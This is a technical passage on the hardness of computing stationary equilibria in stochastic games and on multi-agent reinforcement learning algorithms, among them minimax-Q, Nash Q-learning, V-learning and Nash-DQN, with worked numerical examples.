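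Jin and colleagues could not verify the step of this argument which shows that an approximate fixed point gives an approximate equilibrium. Their own proof covers only the case where 1/(1−γ) and 1/ε are at most polynomial in the size of the game. It relies on a property they call pseudo-linearity, which means that if a player shifts probability towards a better mixture in a single state, the player's value always rises, at a rate between fixed bounds. In the restrain-or-take game with γ = 0.8 and a partner who always restrains, moving halfway from taking to restraining raises the value from 5 to 6.25, a quarter of the full gain of 5. The theorem guarantees at least a tenth of the full gain.

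### When players take turns

Jin and colleagues proved that finding an approximate stationary equilibrium remains PPAD-hard in turn-based games, for every fixed γ from 1/2 up to 1 and a constant ε. In their games the number of players grows with the number of states, and each player controls one state and has non-zero rewards in at most four. Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang (2022), in *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games*, proved hardness for two players with γ = 1/2, also for a constant ε. Turn-based games are easy to solve when γ = 0, because each player takes the action with the highest immediate reward, or when there is a single state, because only one player has a choice.

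Both proofs build games that simulate circuits. Hansen and Nie later found a simpler version, using the circuits from *Pure-Circuit* (2022). In these circuits, each node has the value 0, 1 or "undecided", and each gate restricts the values of the nodes it connects. Finding values that satisfy every gate is PPAD-complete.

Each node u becomes a state in which one player chooses action 0 or 1, and p_u is the probability of action 1. The node counts as 0 if p_u is below about 0.05, as 1 if p_u is above about 0.93, and as undecided otherwise. Action 1 in u gives the other player a reward of 1, and all other rewards at these states are zero.

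Now suppose node v must be the opposite of u, with player 1 choosing in v and player 2 in u. Action 0 in v leads to u. Action 1 leads to a state that gives player 1 a reward of 2/3, after which the game has value 0. Let γ = 1/2.

- Action 1 is worth 1/3 to player 1.
- Action 0 is worth between p_u/2 and p_u/2 + 1/6, where the 1/6 is the most that player 1 can collect after u.
- If u counts as 0, action 0 is worth at most 0.19, so player 1 chooses action 1 and v counts as 1.
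- If u counts as 1, action 0 is worth at least 0.46, so player 1 chooses action 0 and v counts as 0.

An OR gate works the same way, except that one action leads to either of two input states with equal probability. The last type of gate copies u into two states with different thresholds, so even an undecided u produces at least one decided copy.

In every stage game in this construction, one player chooses between two numbers, which is easy once V is known. Finding V is hard because its value in one state depends on the probabilities in others, and circuits can contain loops. Lecture notes from MIT (2024) give a small example with numerical gates. Node a copies node b, while b must be 1 if a is below 1/2 and 0 if a is above 1/2. Only a = b = 1/2 is consistent. A large circuit with many interlocking loops has no first state from which to start. Ties add to the problem, because the stage games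 do not determine how an indifferent player mixes, as in the keep-or-send game.

The circuits remain hard to solve when the nodes split into two groups and every gate connects one group with the other, so the problem is hard even with two players who strictly alternate. With payoffs between 0 and 1, hardness holds for every ε below (3 − 2√2)/288, or about 0.0006. This bound leaves open whether a polynomial-time algorithm could reach an accuracy of, say, 0.01.

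At constant accuracy ε, two-player stochastic games are probably harder than two-player one-shot games. For a one-shot game with m actions per player, a known algorithm finds an approximate equilibrium in about m^(log m) operations. *Pure-Circuit* notes that the one-shot problem therefore can't be PPAD-hard for constant ε unless every problem in PPAD can be solved about that fast. Two-player stochastic games are PPAD-hard at constant ε, so the equivalence with one-shot games holds only when high accuracy can be required or there can be many players.

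### Stationary coarse correlated equilibria are hard too

When Nash equilibria are hard to compute, the usual remedy is a weaker concept. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, a device draws the joint action from a known distribution x, and no player gains by ignoring the device and playing a fixed action b instead:

Σ_a x(a) u_i(a) ≥ Σ_a x(a) u_i(b, a_-i) for every player i and action b,

where u_i is player i's payoff. A player must decide whether to follow the device before hearing its recommendation, whereas in a correlated equilibrium the player may decide afterwards. In a one-shot game these conditions are linear in x. Two players with ten actions each give 100 unknowns and 20 inequalities, which a linear program handles easily.

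In a stochastic game, a stationary coarse correlated equilibrium has one distribution x(·|s) per state, with Q_i(s,·) in place of u_i. Q_i depends on the distributions in all states, so the inequalities now contain products of unknowns. Daskalakis and colleagues proved that finding such an equilibrium is PPAD-hard. Their proof uses turn-based games, where only one player acts in each state. The device then has no choices to correlate, so every coarse correlated equilibrium is in effect a Nash equilibrium, and the hardness of finding stationary Nash equilibria in these games carries over. Correlated equilibria lie between the two concepts, so finding stationary ones is hard as well.

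This left open whether the hardness came only from games in which correlation is useless. *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* (Farina, Kontogiannis and colleagues, July 2026) proved that it does not. The paper considers two players, of whom only one, the controller, affects the transitions. The other player earns 1 for matching the controller's action, and the controller earns 1 whenever the other player plays 1. The controller's action therefore has no effect on its immediate reward, so it chooses only by the values of the next states. To make play in state v the opposite of play in state u, the controller's action 0 in v leads to u and its action 1 leads to a state worth 1/2. With discount factor γ = 1/16 and payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, u is worth at least 0.70 to the controller if the other player mostly plays 1 there, and at most 0.30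 if the other player mostly plays 0. In v, the controller therefore plays 0 in the first case and 1 in the second, and the other player copies it.

The table compares the settings of these results. "Constant" means some fixed ε > 0 that does not depend on the size of the game, and the accuracy must hold from every starting state.

| Result | Concept and moves | Players | Discount factor | Accuracy |
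|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues | Nash, simultaneous | any number | any γ < 1 | 1/L, L in binary |
| Jin and colleagues | Nash, turn-based | grows with the game | any fixed γ in [1/2, 1) | constant |
| Daskalakis and colleagues | Nash, turn-based; coarse correlated, simultaneous | 2 | 1/2 | constant |
| Hansen and Nie | Nash, turn-based | 2 | 1/2 | any ε below about 0.0006 |
| Farina and colleagues | coarse correlated, one controller | 2 | any fixed γ in [1/16, 1) | constant |

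### Letting the policy depend on time

Coarse correlated equilibria are no longer hard to compute if policies may change from step to step. The game can be cut off after H steps, where H is about ln(1/ε)/(1−γ), because everything later is worth at most ε when payoffs are scaled to a range of 1. For γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, H is 46. A backward sweep then solves one linear program per state and step, and the players can do anything after step H. Daskalakis and colleagues point out that this takes polynomial time when the game is known, and they also give a polynomial method for players who must learn the game.

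In turn-based games, the sweep finds a Nash equilibrium, since each stage game is a single player's choice. Jin and colleagues prove that this takes polynomial time if 1/(1−γ) is polynomial in the size of the game. In the keep-or-send game, the sweep finds the cyclic equilibrium. When players move simultaneously, the sweep has to find a Nash equilibrium of every stage game, so the Nash version of the problem remains PPAD-complete even over a finite horizon.

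Policies that can change with the time step need a table H times as large and a clock that all players share. In turn-based games, the difficulty comes entirely from requiring players to behave the same way at every visit to a state.

Farina and colleagues describe another way to avoid this difficulty in games with one controller. A device draws a pair of stationary policies once, at the start, and recommends that pair forever. Standard learning methods efficiently find a coarse correlated equilibrium of this kind. The initial draw links the players' behaviour across states, which a device that draws afresh at each visit cannot do.

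Stationary equilibria are easy to find in some restricted games, including those with zero-sum or shared rewards. Jin and colleagues give polynomial-time methods for two more classes. The first is turn-based games with a fixed number of states. The second is turn-based games in which each player controls one state and receives rewards only there, all of the same sign. Games in the second class have a pure equilibrium, and players reach an approximate one by improving their policies in turn. The keep-or-send game, which has no pure stationary equilibrium, falls outside this class because each player also receives rewards in the other's state.

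### A PCP theorem for PPAD

The results above require accuracy from every starting state. A weaker requirement is that no player can gain more than ε by deviating, on average over a given distribution of starting states. With 1,000 equally likely starting states and ε = 0.001, a player could still gain up to 1 from a single state. In the circuit games, policies that meet this weaker requirement may violate a constant fraction of the gates, so the hardness of satisfying every gate does not show that such policies are hard to find.

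Daskalakis and colleagues handled this in two ways. They proved hardness for an accuracy of c/S, where c is a constant and S the number of states, which is strict enough to rule out large errors anywhere. For constant accuracy, they assumed a conjecture of Babichenko, Papadimitriou and Rubinstein that, for some constant δ > 0, it is PPAD-hard even to satisfy a fraction 1 − δ of the gates. The conjecture is called "PCP for PPAD" after the PCP theorem on probabilistically checkable proofs, by which it is NP-hard to tell satisfiable formulas from those in which every assignment violates a constant fraction of the clauses. It has several versions, with numerical or logical gates. *Fisher Markets with Approximately Optimal Bundles* (2026) proves that four of them are equivalent, so a proof of any one would also establish the results that assume the others.

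The *OpenAI Math Collection* lists a quasilinear PCP theorem for PPAD among the results OpenAI released on October 6, 2026. With such a theorem, two hardness results no longer need to assume the statement as a conjecture. The first is that it is PPAD-hard to find a stationary Nash equilibrium of a two-player turn-based game with γ = 1/2 to constant accuracy on average over starting states. The second is the same result for stationary coarse correlated equilibria, including in Farina and colleagues' games with one controller. Papers from the same month, such as Garrido-Merchán's survey and *Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria* (2026), still treat the statement as a conjecture.

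The problem therefore stays hard even when accuracy is required only on average over states, not at every state. It might still become easy with a much cruder target, because the theorem covers only some small δ. *Tight Inapproximability for Generalized Circuits* (2026) gives explicit thresholds for the fraction of violated gates above which versions of the circuit problem can be solved in polynomial time.

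A translation is quasilinear if the size of the translated problem grows only slightly faster than that of the original. If the original takes about 2^n steps and the translation squares its size, the bound for a translated problem of size N is only 2^√N, whereas a quasilinear translation keeps the bound nearly exponential. Such bounds still depend on an assumption about how long PPAD problems take. *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria* (Rubinstein, 2016) assumes that they need exponential time and proves that the m^(log m) algorithm for one-shot games is then essentially the best possible. The better-known Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns satisfiability, is false according to a proof by OpenAI's models, reported on October 27 in *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* (Moon, 2026). Rubinstein's assumption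 is a separate one, but the analogy with that hypothesis no longer supports it.

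## Learning a solution from play

Methods for solving a known game use the game's rewards and transition probabilities. Players who know neither can still observe the results of their actions. Several learning algorithms use these observations to estimate the Q-functions in the Nash-Bellman equation. Most of them extend Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced for a single agent in 1989.

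### From Q-learning to minimax-Q

A Q-learner keeps a table of estimates Q(s,a). After taking action a in state s, receiving reward r and arriving in s', it changes one entry:

Q(s,a) ← (1−α) Q(s,a) + α { r + γ max_a' Q(s',a') }.

The expression in braces is the target, a random sample of the right-hand side of the Bellman equation for Q. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the entry moves towards the target. Because s' occurs with probability P(s'|s,a), averaging over many visits replaces the sum over next states, so the learner does not need to know P. The estimates converge to the optimal Q if two conditions hold. The learner must try every action in every state infinitely often, and the learning rates for each entry must have an infinite sum but a finite sum of squares, as 1, 1/2, 1/3, … do. The sampling noise then averages out, and the contraction brings the estimates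 to the solution.

This argument fails when an opponent is also learning, because the reward and next state that follow the agent's action depend on a policy that keeps changing. Littman (1994), in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, avoided the problem in two-player zero-sum games by storing an entry for each joint action and replacing the maximum with the minimax value:

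Q(s,a) ← (1−α) Q(s,a) + α { r + γ val(Q(s',·)) }.

Given both players' actions, the expected reward and the probabilities of the next state do not depend on the players' policies. The minimax update is also a contraction, so the single-agent convergence proof applies here too. Littman introduced the algorithm, minimax-Q, in a 1994 paper and later worked out the conditions for convergence with Csaba Szepesvári, as he recalls in *A Retrospective for "Markov games that people play"*.

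Littman tested minimax-Q on a simplified soccer game. Two players on a four-by-five grid can each step in one of four directions or stand still. A player who carries the ball into the correct goal scores a point, and a player who walks into the other player loses the ball. The game has 760 states (20 × 19 positions and two possible owners of the ball), so the table has 19,000 entries. Each learner trained for a million steps with γ = 0.9, either against random play or against another learner of the same kind. Littman then froze each learner's policy and measured how often it won against three opponents, the last of which used Q-learning to find the frozen policy's weaknesses.

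| Learner | Trained against | Wins against random play | Wins against a hand-built player | Wins against its challenger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| minimax-Q | random play | 99.3% | 48.1% | 35.0% |
| minimax-Q | minimax-Q | 99.3% | 53.7% | 37.5% |
| Q-learning | random play | 99.4% | 26.1% | 0% |
| Q-learning | Q-learning | 99.5% | 76.3% | 0% |

Q-learning finds deterministic policies, and every deterministic attack in this game has a perfect defence, so the Q-learners won no games against their challengers. Littman attributes one Q-learner's 76.3% against the hand-built player to luck in finding a defence that suited that opponent. An optimal policy would break even with any challenger, but the minimax-Q policies did worse because they had not converged after a million steps, about 53 per table entry.

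A drawback of minimax-Q is that a converged learner plays the same cautious policy against weak and strong opponents. In 100,000 steps against a random opponent, a Q-learner trained against that opponent finished 11,300 games and won nearly all of them, while a minimax-Q learner with the same training finished only 6,500.

### The Nash Q-learning update

In a general-sum game a player's own table is not enough, because an equilibrium of the next stage game depends on everybody's payoffs. In Nash Q-learning, Hu and Wellman therefore have each agent keep a table for every player and observe every player's actions and rewards. After joint action a in state s, the agent updates the table of each player j:

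Q_j(s,a) ← (1−α) Q_j(s,a) + α { r_j + γ Nash_j(Q_1(s',·), …, Q_n(s',·)) }.

If all agents start with the same tables and select equilibria in the same way, their tables stay identical.

Suppose that, before an update in the restrain-or-take game with γ = 0.8, the estimates in state A are 4.4 for each player if both restrain, 4.2 for a lone taker, 1.2 for a lone restrainer and 1 for each player if both take. Both players then restrain, receive 2 each and stay in A.

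1. The agent treats the estimates in A as a one-shot game. Restraining is better whatever the other player does, so the only equilibrium is for both to restrain, with payoffs (4.4, 4.4).
2. The target for each player is 2 + 0.8 × 4.4 = 5.52.
3. With α = 0.1, the entry for joint restraint becomes 0.9 × 4.4 + 0.1 × 5.52 = 4.512 in both tables. The other entries do not change.

Suppose player 1 takes and player 2 restrains on the next step. If play leaves A, player 1's target is the reward of 3. If play stays in A, the target is 3 + 0.8 × 4.512, about 6.61. Each outcome has probability 1/2, so the average target is 4.80, the same value the equation gives using the transition probabilities.

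Further updates would move these tables towards the solution with value 10. But if the tables start at zero, the result depends on which joint actions the players try first. If they try all four equally often, the entry for a lone taker grows fastest, the stage game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, and the tables settle at the solution with value 1. If they restrain together many times before trying anything else, and choose the equilibrium with the highest total payoff, the entry for joint restraint climbs towards 10. Once it passes 5, taking alone is worth less on average than restraining together, so later experiments with taking no longer change the equilibrium.

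### Two conditions for convergence

Hu and Wellman proved that the tables converge to equilibrium Q-functions, given suitable learning rates and endless exploration, if one of two conditions holds:

- Every stage game that arises during learning has a global optimum, a joint action that gives each player the highest payoff available to them in that game, and the agents use its payoffs in their updates.
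- Every stage game that arises during learning has a saddle point, an equilibrium in which no player is worse off if the others deviate, and the agents use its payoffs.

Either condition restores the contraction, because it reduces the Nash operator to a maximum or a minimax, both of which are known to contract. At a global optimum, player i's payoff is the largest entry in Q_i(s,·), as it would be for a single agent who controls all the actions. At a saddle point, player i's strategy guarantees the equilibrium payoff whatever the others do, and the others' strategies prevent player i from getting more, so the payoff is the minimax value of player i's own table. Games with shared rewards always meet the first condition, and two-player zero-sum games always meet the second.

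The same condition must hold in all the stage games, a requirement that Bowling added after finding the flaw in the 1998 proof. The restrain-or-take game shows why this requirement matters. If both players value state A at 2.6, joint restraint gives each player the highest payoff in the table, 4.08, so it is a global optimum. If they value it at 2.4, both taking is a saddle point, because a player who takes gets 1 if the other also takes and 3.96 if the other switches to restraint. Each stage game satisfies one of the conditions, but the equilibrium payoff drops from 4.08 in the first to 1 in the second.

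It is also hard to know in advance whether a game meets the conditions, because they apply to the estimated tables that the agents encounter during learning as well as to the final ones.

Under each condition, the payoff can be computed from player i's table alone, so the other tables are unnecessary. *Friend-or-Foe Q-Learning in General-Sum Games* (Littman, 2001) bases an algorithm on this observation. The learner is told whether each other player is a friend or a foe. With one other player, it uses the largest entry of its own table for a friend and the minimax value for a foe. It needs to see the other player's actions but not their rewards, and it converges in every game.

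Friend-or-foe learning learns the cooperative upper bound on value for friends and the worst-case lower bound for foes. In the restrain-or-take game, friends learn the value 10 and foes learn 1, and both values solve the Nash-Bellman equation. In the keep-or-send game, they learn values that no stationary equilibrium gives. The method always converges, but its policies are guaranteed to be an equilibrium only when the stage games of the solution have a global optimum or a saddle point of the right kind.

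### The two grid games

Hu and Wellman tested Nash Q-learning on two games played on a three-by-three grid. The players start in the two bottom corners and move one square at a time. If both try to enter the same square, they bounce back, unless the square is a goal they share. In the first game, each player heads for the opposite top corner. In the second, both head for the middle of the top row, and moving up from a starting corner succeeds only half the time. Each game ends as soon as a player reaches a goal.

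In the first game, all equilibria have the same Q-function, and learning always converged. The second game has three equilibrium Q-functions, and learning sometimes failed. In both games, the stage games that arose during learning violated the theorem's conditions.

It is easy to see where the three Q-functions come from by using the rewards of Zehfroosh and Tanner (2020), in *PAC Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for General-Sum Markov Games*, where a player gets 1 for reaching the goal and nothing otherwise, with γ = 0.8. The quickest route takes three moves and is worth 0.8² = 0.64. A player can be sure of it only by first moving sideways into the bottom middle square, which has room for one. If each player takes a free shortest route after the first move, the stage game at the start is:

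| | Player 2 goes to the middle | Player 2 goes up |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 goes to the middle | 0.8v_1, 0.8v_2 | 0.64, 0.32 |
| Player 1 goes up | 0.32, 0.64 | 0.32 + 0.2v_1, 0.32 + 0.2v_2 |

Here v_1 and v_2 are the players' values at the start, which apply again if neither player moves. In one solution, player 1 takes the middle and the values are (0.64, 0.32). In another, player 2 takes it. In the third, each player tries the middle with probability 0.82 and has a value of 0.33. Zehfroosh and Tanner count two equilibria in this game, presumably because they leave out this mixed one. None of the three is a global optimum or a saddle point.

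Hu and Wellman compared Nash Q-learning with single-agent Q-learning, in which each agent ignores the other, by how often both agents ended up on a joint optimal path. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* reports that Nash Q-learning succeeded in 100% of trials in the first game, compared with 20% for single-agent Q-learning. In the second game, Nash Q-learning succeeded in 68% to 90% of trials. Zehfroosh and Tanner quote 79% for that game, the midpoint of this range. When only one player used Nash Q-learning, both still did better than two single-agent learners.

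Zehfroosh and Tanner changed the update to obtain a bound on learning time. Their Delayed Nash Q-learning starts every entry at the highest possible value, 1/(1−γ), so untried actions look attractive. It collects a batch of samples before changing an entry and only ever lowers it. They prove that, with high probability, both players do nearly as well as in the equilibrium, or better, at all but about

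S A_1 A_2 / (ε⁴ (1−γ)^8)

steps, where S is the number of states and A_i the number of actions of player i. For the grid games with ε = 0.06, this is roughly 3 × 10^13 steps before constants and logarithms. In practice the algorithm reached an equilibrium in all 50 runs of each game, after about 446,000 steps in the first and 485,000 in the second.

Their theorem assumes that each stage game has a global optimum or a saddle point, but the type may differ between stage games. The proof treats the two types separately and relies on state values never rising when table entries fall, which can fail when the types are mixed. In the restrain-or-take game with a guess of 2.4, lowering the lone taker's entry from 3.96 to 3.90 makes joint restraint a global optimum and can raise the value from 1 to 3.92. The second grid game also violates the assumption, so the theorem does not explain the algorithm's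 success there.

### How many samples a learner needs

Later work gives much smaller bounds for games that restart after H steps. Each run of H steps is an episode, and the players want to reach an ε-approximate equilibrium in as few episodes as possible. They must also explore, because they cannot learn what happens in a state they never visit.

Qinghua Liu, Tiancheng Yu, Yu Bai and Chi Jin published Nash-VI, a method for two-player zero-sum games, in 2021. It estimates the transition probabilities from counts and runs a backward sweep before each episode. The sweep computes an upper Q-table, which adds a bonus to entries with few visits so that they lie above the true values with high probability, and a lower Q-table, which subtracts the same bonus. In each state, player 1 maximises the upper values and player 2 minimises the lower ones. This is a general-sum game, whose Nash equilibria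 can be hard to find, so the algorithm computes a coarse correlated equilibrium by linear programming instead. The players follow it for one episode, which leads them to entries where the two tables differ. When the upper and lower values of the first state are within ε of each other, neither player can gain much by deviating from their own part of the policy.

Nash-VI needs about H³ S A_1 A_2 / ε² episodes, up to constants and logarithms. Any method needs at least about H³ S (A_1 + A_2) / ε². The two bounds differ because Nash-VI keeps a table with an entry for each of the A_1 A_2 joint actions in every state. A version for n players, which solves a general-sum stage game in each state, needs about H⁴ S² A_1 ⋯ A_n / ε² episodes.

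V-learning, which Chi Jin, Qinghua Liu, Yuanhao Wang and Tiancheng Yu published in the same year, removes the product. Each player stores one value per state and step, and no Q-table. On the t-th visit to state s at step h, the player acts, sees the reward r_i and next state s', and updates

V_i,h(s) ← (1−α_t) V_i,h(s) + α_t { r_i + V_i,h+1(s') + bonus }, with α_t = (H+1)/(H+t).

For H = 10, the learning rate is 1 on the first visit and 0.1 on the hundredth. To choose actions, the player runs a separate bandit algorithm in each state. The algorithm chooses repeatedly between options whose payoffs can change in any way over time. The other players' behaviour is one more reason for payoffs to change, so the player doesn't need to observe it. Learning takes about H^5 S A / ε² episodes, where A is the largest number of actions any one player has.

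The table shows both bounds for H = 10, S = 100, ten actions per player and ε = 1, when an episode's total reward lies between 0 and 10.

| Players | Joint actions | Nash-VI | V-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, zero-sum | 100 | 10^7 episodes | 10^8 episodes |
| 10, general-sum | 10^10 | 10^18 episodes | 10^8 episodes |

With two players, V-learning is worse unless each player has more than H² = 100 actions. With many players, V-learning is the only feasible method of the two. It finds a Nash equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games, but in general-sum games it finds only a correlated or coarse correlated equilibrium, which is an easier problem. This restriction is unavoidable, because Babichenko, Rubinstein and others have proved that finding an approximate Nash equilibrium of even a one-shot game can require a number of payoff samples that grows exponentially with the number of players.

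The policy V-learning returns is also awkward to use. At each step, a player picks one of the earlier visits to the current state at random and acts as they did then. The policy therefore depends on past random draws, and the player must store the whole training history. Nash-VI, by contrast, returns one table of probabilities for each state and step.

### Players who never solve a stage game

All methods that update with a Nash payoff must build and solve stage games, and most need players to agree on which equilibrium to use. The review *Independent Learning in Stochastic Games* concludes that such methods are better seen as ways to compute an equilibrium than as natural behaviour for self-interested players. It also describes the opposite extreme, a minimal-information setting where players see only the state and their own rewards and may not know that an opponent exists.

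Plain Q-learning works with this little information, and sometimes it is enough. The economics survey includes simulations of two firms that repeatedly choose quantities or prices from 0 to 9. In 20 runs of 50,000 rounds, independent Q-learners settled on an average quantity of 2.95, close to the equilibrium of 3, and on the equilibrium price of 4. Nash Q-learning did no better, with an average quantity of 2.89. Both games have a single state and equilibria in pure strategies, so the simulations avoid the difficulty that made the Q-learners fail in Littman's soccer game.

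Players who adjust mixed strategies towards whichever action currently has the highest payoff can circle an equilibrium forever, as in the zero-sum table with payoffs 2, −1, −1 and 1. Under "Win or Learn Fast", a rule Michael Bowling and Manuela Veloso published in 2002, a player adapts slowly when the current policy does better than the player's average past policy and quickly otherwise. They proved that an idealised version converges in every one-shot game with two players and two actions each. If players adapt twice as fast when losing as when winning, each trip around a mixed equilibrium reduces their distance from it to a quarter of what it was.

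For stochastic games, the main idea is to separate the speeds of two estimates. Each player keeps a table q_i(s,a_i) over their own actions and a value v_i(s). After each step the player does the following:

1. Move q_i(s,a_i) quickly towards r_i + γ v_i(s').
2. Move v_i(s) slowly towards the average of q_i(s,·) under the player's current policy.
3. On the next visit to s, choose actions with probabilities that increase smoothly with q_i(s,·).

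Because v_i changes slowly, the players in effect repeat the same stage game in each state. In a zero-sum stage game, these smoothed replies settle near the equilibrium, and the slow update of v_i then approximates a step of Shapley's value iteration. The players reach an approximate solution of the Nash-Bellman equation without representing a stage game. In the soccer game, each player would store 3,800 entries and 760 values instead of 19,000 entries.

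Different learning speeds also help in policy gradient methods, where each player directly adjusts their policy in the direction that most increases their expected reward. Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich, in *Independent Policy Gradient Methods for Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (2020), proved that two players who do this independently in a zero-sum game reach a minimax equilibrium if one learns much more slowly than the other. The fast player then stays close to a best reply, so the slow player improves against a nearly worst-case opponent. Their bound covers a finite number of episodes, while most earlier results for independent learners hold only in the limit.

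The approach extends to Markov potential games, where a single function of all the policies changes by exactly as much as a player's value when that player alone changes policy. Games with a shared reward are the simplest case. Maheshwari, Wu and colleagues (2022) have each player update a Q-estimate quickly and the policy slowly, by mixing in the action that currently looks best. Each improvement by one player raises the common function, so the policies cannot cycle, and they converge to the set of stationary Nash equilibria. The theorem does not establish which equilibrium they reach. In the Red-Blue game, where two Reds are worth 20 and two Blues 10, that set also includes both players choosing Blue.

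Until recently, zero-sum games and games with shared rewards mostly needed separate algorithms or proofs. *Actor-Dual-Critic Dynamics for Zero-sum and Identical-Interest Stochastic Games* (2026) proves that one set of learning rules converges both in two-player zero-sum games and in shared-reward games with any number of players. Each player has an actor, which holds the policy, and two critics, which estimate what actions are worth. One critic reacts quickly to observed payoffs and the other slowly learns the long-run values. Players use only their own payoffs and explore at random with a small probability.

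The proof is harder when players share rewards. The Bellman operator that takes the maximum over joint actions is a contraction, but players who act independently do not compute that maximum, and different equilibria can have different values. The proof instead relies on the value estimates almost never falling, because each player's reply to the others tends to raise the common payoff. Since the estimates are also bounded, they converge.

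The limit is an approximate equilibrium whose error is proportional to the exploration rate. For example, suppose both players in the Red-Blue game have settled on Red but choose a random colour 10% of the time. Each then plays Red with probability 0.95, and the average reward is 1.81 instead of 2. With 5% exploration it is 1.90, so the loss is about half as large.

### Neural networks in place of tables

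When states are images or board positions, a neural network has to replace the table. Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes Nash-DQN, a network for two-player zero-sum games. Casgrain and colleagues use the same name for an unrelated algorithm for continuous actions. Ding's network takes a state and outputs one Q-value for each joint action. An Atari controller has 18 actions, so a two-player game needs up to 324 outputs. For each recorded step (s, a, r, s'), training moves the output for a towards r + γ val(Q(s',·)), where a slightly older copy of the network computes Q(s',·). This is the minimax-Q update. It requires solving one zero-sum game for every recorded step in every round of training, so Ding also compares the speed and accuracy of different solvers.

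A second version, Nash-DQN-Exploiter, trains an additional opponent solely to beat the main agent, so that the main agent gathers experience where its policy is weakest. Ding and his co-authors evaluated the agents much as Littman did in 1994, by freezing them and training new opponents against them. On two-player Atari games, these opponents could exploit policies from several established self-play methods, but the two Nash-DQN agents were harder to exploit.

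One output per joint action is impractical with many players. A common shortcut writes each player's Q-function as a sum of two-player tables, one for each opponent:

Q_i(s,a) ≈ Σ_{j≠i} Q_ij(s,a_i,a_j).

If each player's Q-function is a sum of pairwise terms, one per opponent, ten players with ten actions each need only 90 tables of 100 numbers. Such a sum cannot represent payoffs that depend jointly on several opponents' actions. In an auction, for example, a bidder may get 1 if both rivals bid low and 0 otherwise. The closest sum of pairwise terms gives 0.75 when both bid low, 0.25 when one does and −0.25 when neither does. Finding a Nash equilibrium also remains PPAD-hard for stage games of this form.

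In the board game Diplomacy, seven players move armies and fleets simultaneously, with more than 10^20 possible actions per turn. Even a single player's actions are too numerous to list. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021), Anton Bakhtin, David Wu, Adam Lerer and Noam Brown used only self-play to train an agent, DORA, for the "no-press" version of the game, which has no negotiation.

The rules of Diplomacy are known, so DORA needs no Q-function. One network estimates the value of a position for each player, and another proposes plausible actions. At each position the program does the following:

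1. It samples a limited set of proposed actions for each player.
2. It computes the payoffs of a stage game by simulating the turn and evaluating the resulting position.
3. It approximates an equilibrium by having simulated players repeatedly shift towards actions they regret not having taken.
4. It trains the value network on the equilibrium payoffs and the proposal network on the equilibrium strategies.

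This is value iteration with the Nash operator, restricted to sampled actions. The program also searches outside the sample for actions that would beat the current equilibrium strategies, and adds them to the proposals.

In a two-player version of Diplomacy, DORA performed better than expert humans. In the seven-player game, Bakhtin and his co-authors compared DORA with an agent that had first learned from records of human games. A single agent of either type did poorly against six of the other, which they interpreted as the first strong evidence that Diplomacy has multiple equilibria. In a two-player zero-sum game, optimal players do no worse when they follow different equilibria, because their equilibrium strategies are interchangeable. With seven players, self-play may find one equilibrium while human players follow another.

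The group's next agents, described in 2022, therefore stayed close to human play. The equilibrium search penalises each simulated player for departing from a model of human behaviour, so it favours equilibria that people might reach. In a 200-game tournament with 62 human participants, two of these agents ranked first and third.

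## Continuous actions: linear-quadratic games and Nash-DQN

When an action is a real number, such as a trading rate or a steering angle, a stage game has infinitely many joint actions, so its payoffs can't be listed in a table. In linear-quadratic games, the Nash operator still reduces to a system of linear equations. Nash-DQN, an algorithm by Casgrain and colleagues, uses neural networks to approximate other games as linear-quadratic at each state.

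### A stage game that linear equations solve

In a linear-quadratic game, the next state depends linearly on the current state and the actions, and each player's cost is quadratic. Control theory writes x for the state and u_i for player i's action, and its players minimise costs. V_i and Q_i are therefore costs here. The state moves according to

x' = Ax + B_1u_1 + … + B_nu_n,

and player i pays xᵀC_i x + u_iᵀR_i u_i at each step. Both x and u_i may be vectors, and A, B_i, C_i and R_i are fixed matrices. R_i is positive definite, so every action other than zero costs something.

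Suppose the value functions are quadratic, V_i(x) = xᵀP_i x. Then

Q_i(x,u) = xᵀC_i x + u_iᵀR_i u_i + γ x'ᵀP_i x'

is quadratic in the actions and convex in u_i. Player i's best reply is the point where the derivative with respect to u_i is zero:

R_i u_i + γ B_iᵀP_i (Ax + B_1u_1 + … + B_nu_n) = 0.

These n conditions together form one system of linear equations in the actions. If it has exactly one solution, each player's equilibrium action is a fixed multiple of the state, u_i = −K_i x. Let F = A − B_1K_1 − … − B_nK_n, so that x' = Fx. The equilibrium cost is again quadratic in x, and the Nash-Bellman equation becomes

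P_i = C_i + K_iᵀR_iK_i + γ FᵀP_iF, for i = 1, …, n.

These are the coupled Riccati equations. With one player, they reduce to the Riccati equation of optimal control. With several players, each player's K_j affects every P_i through F.

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out in *On Finite-Horizon Approximation of an Infinite-Horizon Feedback Nash Equilibrium* that positive definite costs do not guarantee a solvable linear system. For example, suppose player 1 minimises u_1² + (u_1 + 2u_2 + c_1)² and player 2 minimises u_2² + (2u_1 + u_2 + c_2)², where c_1 and c_2 depend on the state. The best replies are u_1 = −u_2 − c_1/2 and u_2 = −u_1 − c_2/2, so at an equilibrium u_1 + u_2 must equal both −c_1/2 and −c_2/2. No equilibrium exists if c_1 and c_2 differ, and infinitely many exist if they are equal. The Fink-Takahashi theorem does not apply because the actions are unbounded.

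### Two players steering one number

Let x be a number, such as the difference between a shared quantity and its target. Two players can each raise or lower x, so the next state is x' = x + u_1 + u_2. Player i's loss per step is x² + u_i², and the discount factor is γ = 0.9.

The players are identical, so try V_i(x) = px² for both, and write g = γp. Each player's condition is u_i + g(x + u_1 + u_2) = 0, which gives

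u_i = −g/(1 + 2g) × x and x' = x/(1 + 2g).

Substituting these into the cost gives one equation for p:

p = 1 + (g² + g)/(1 + 2g)².

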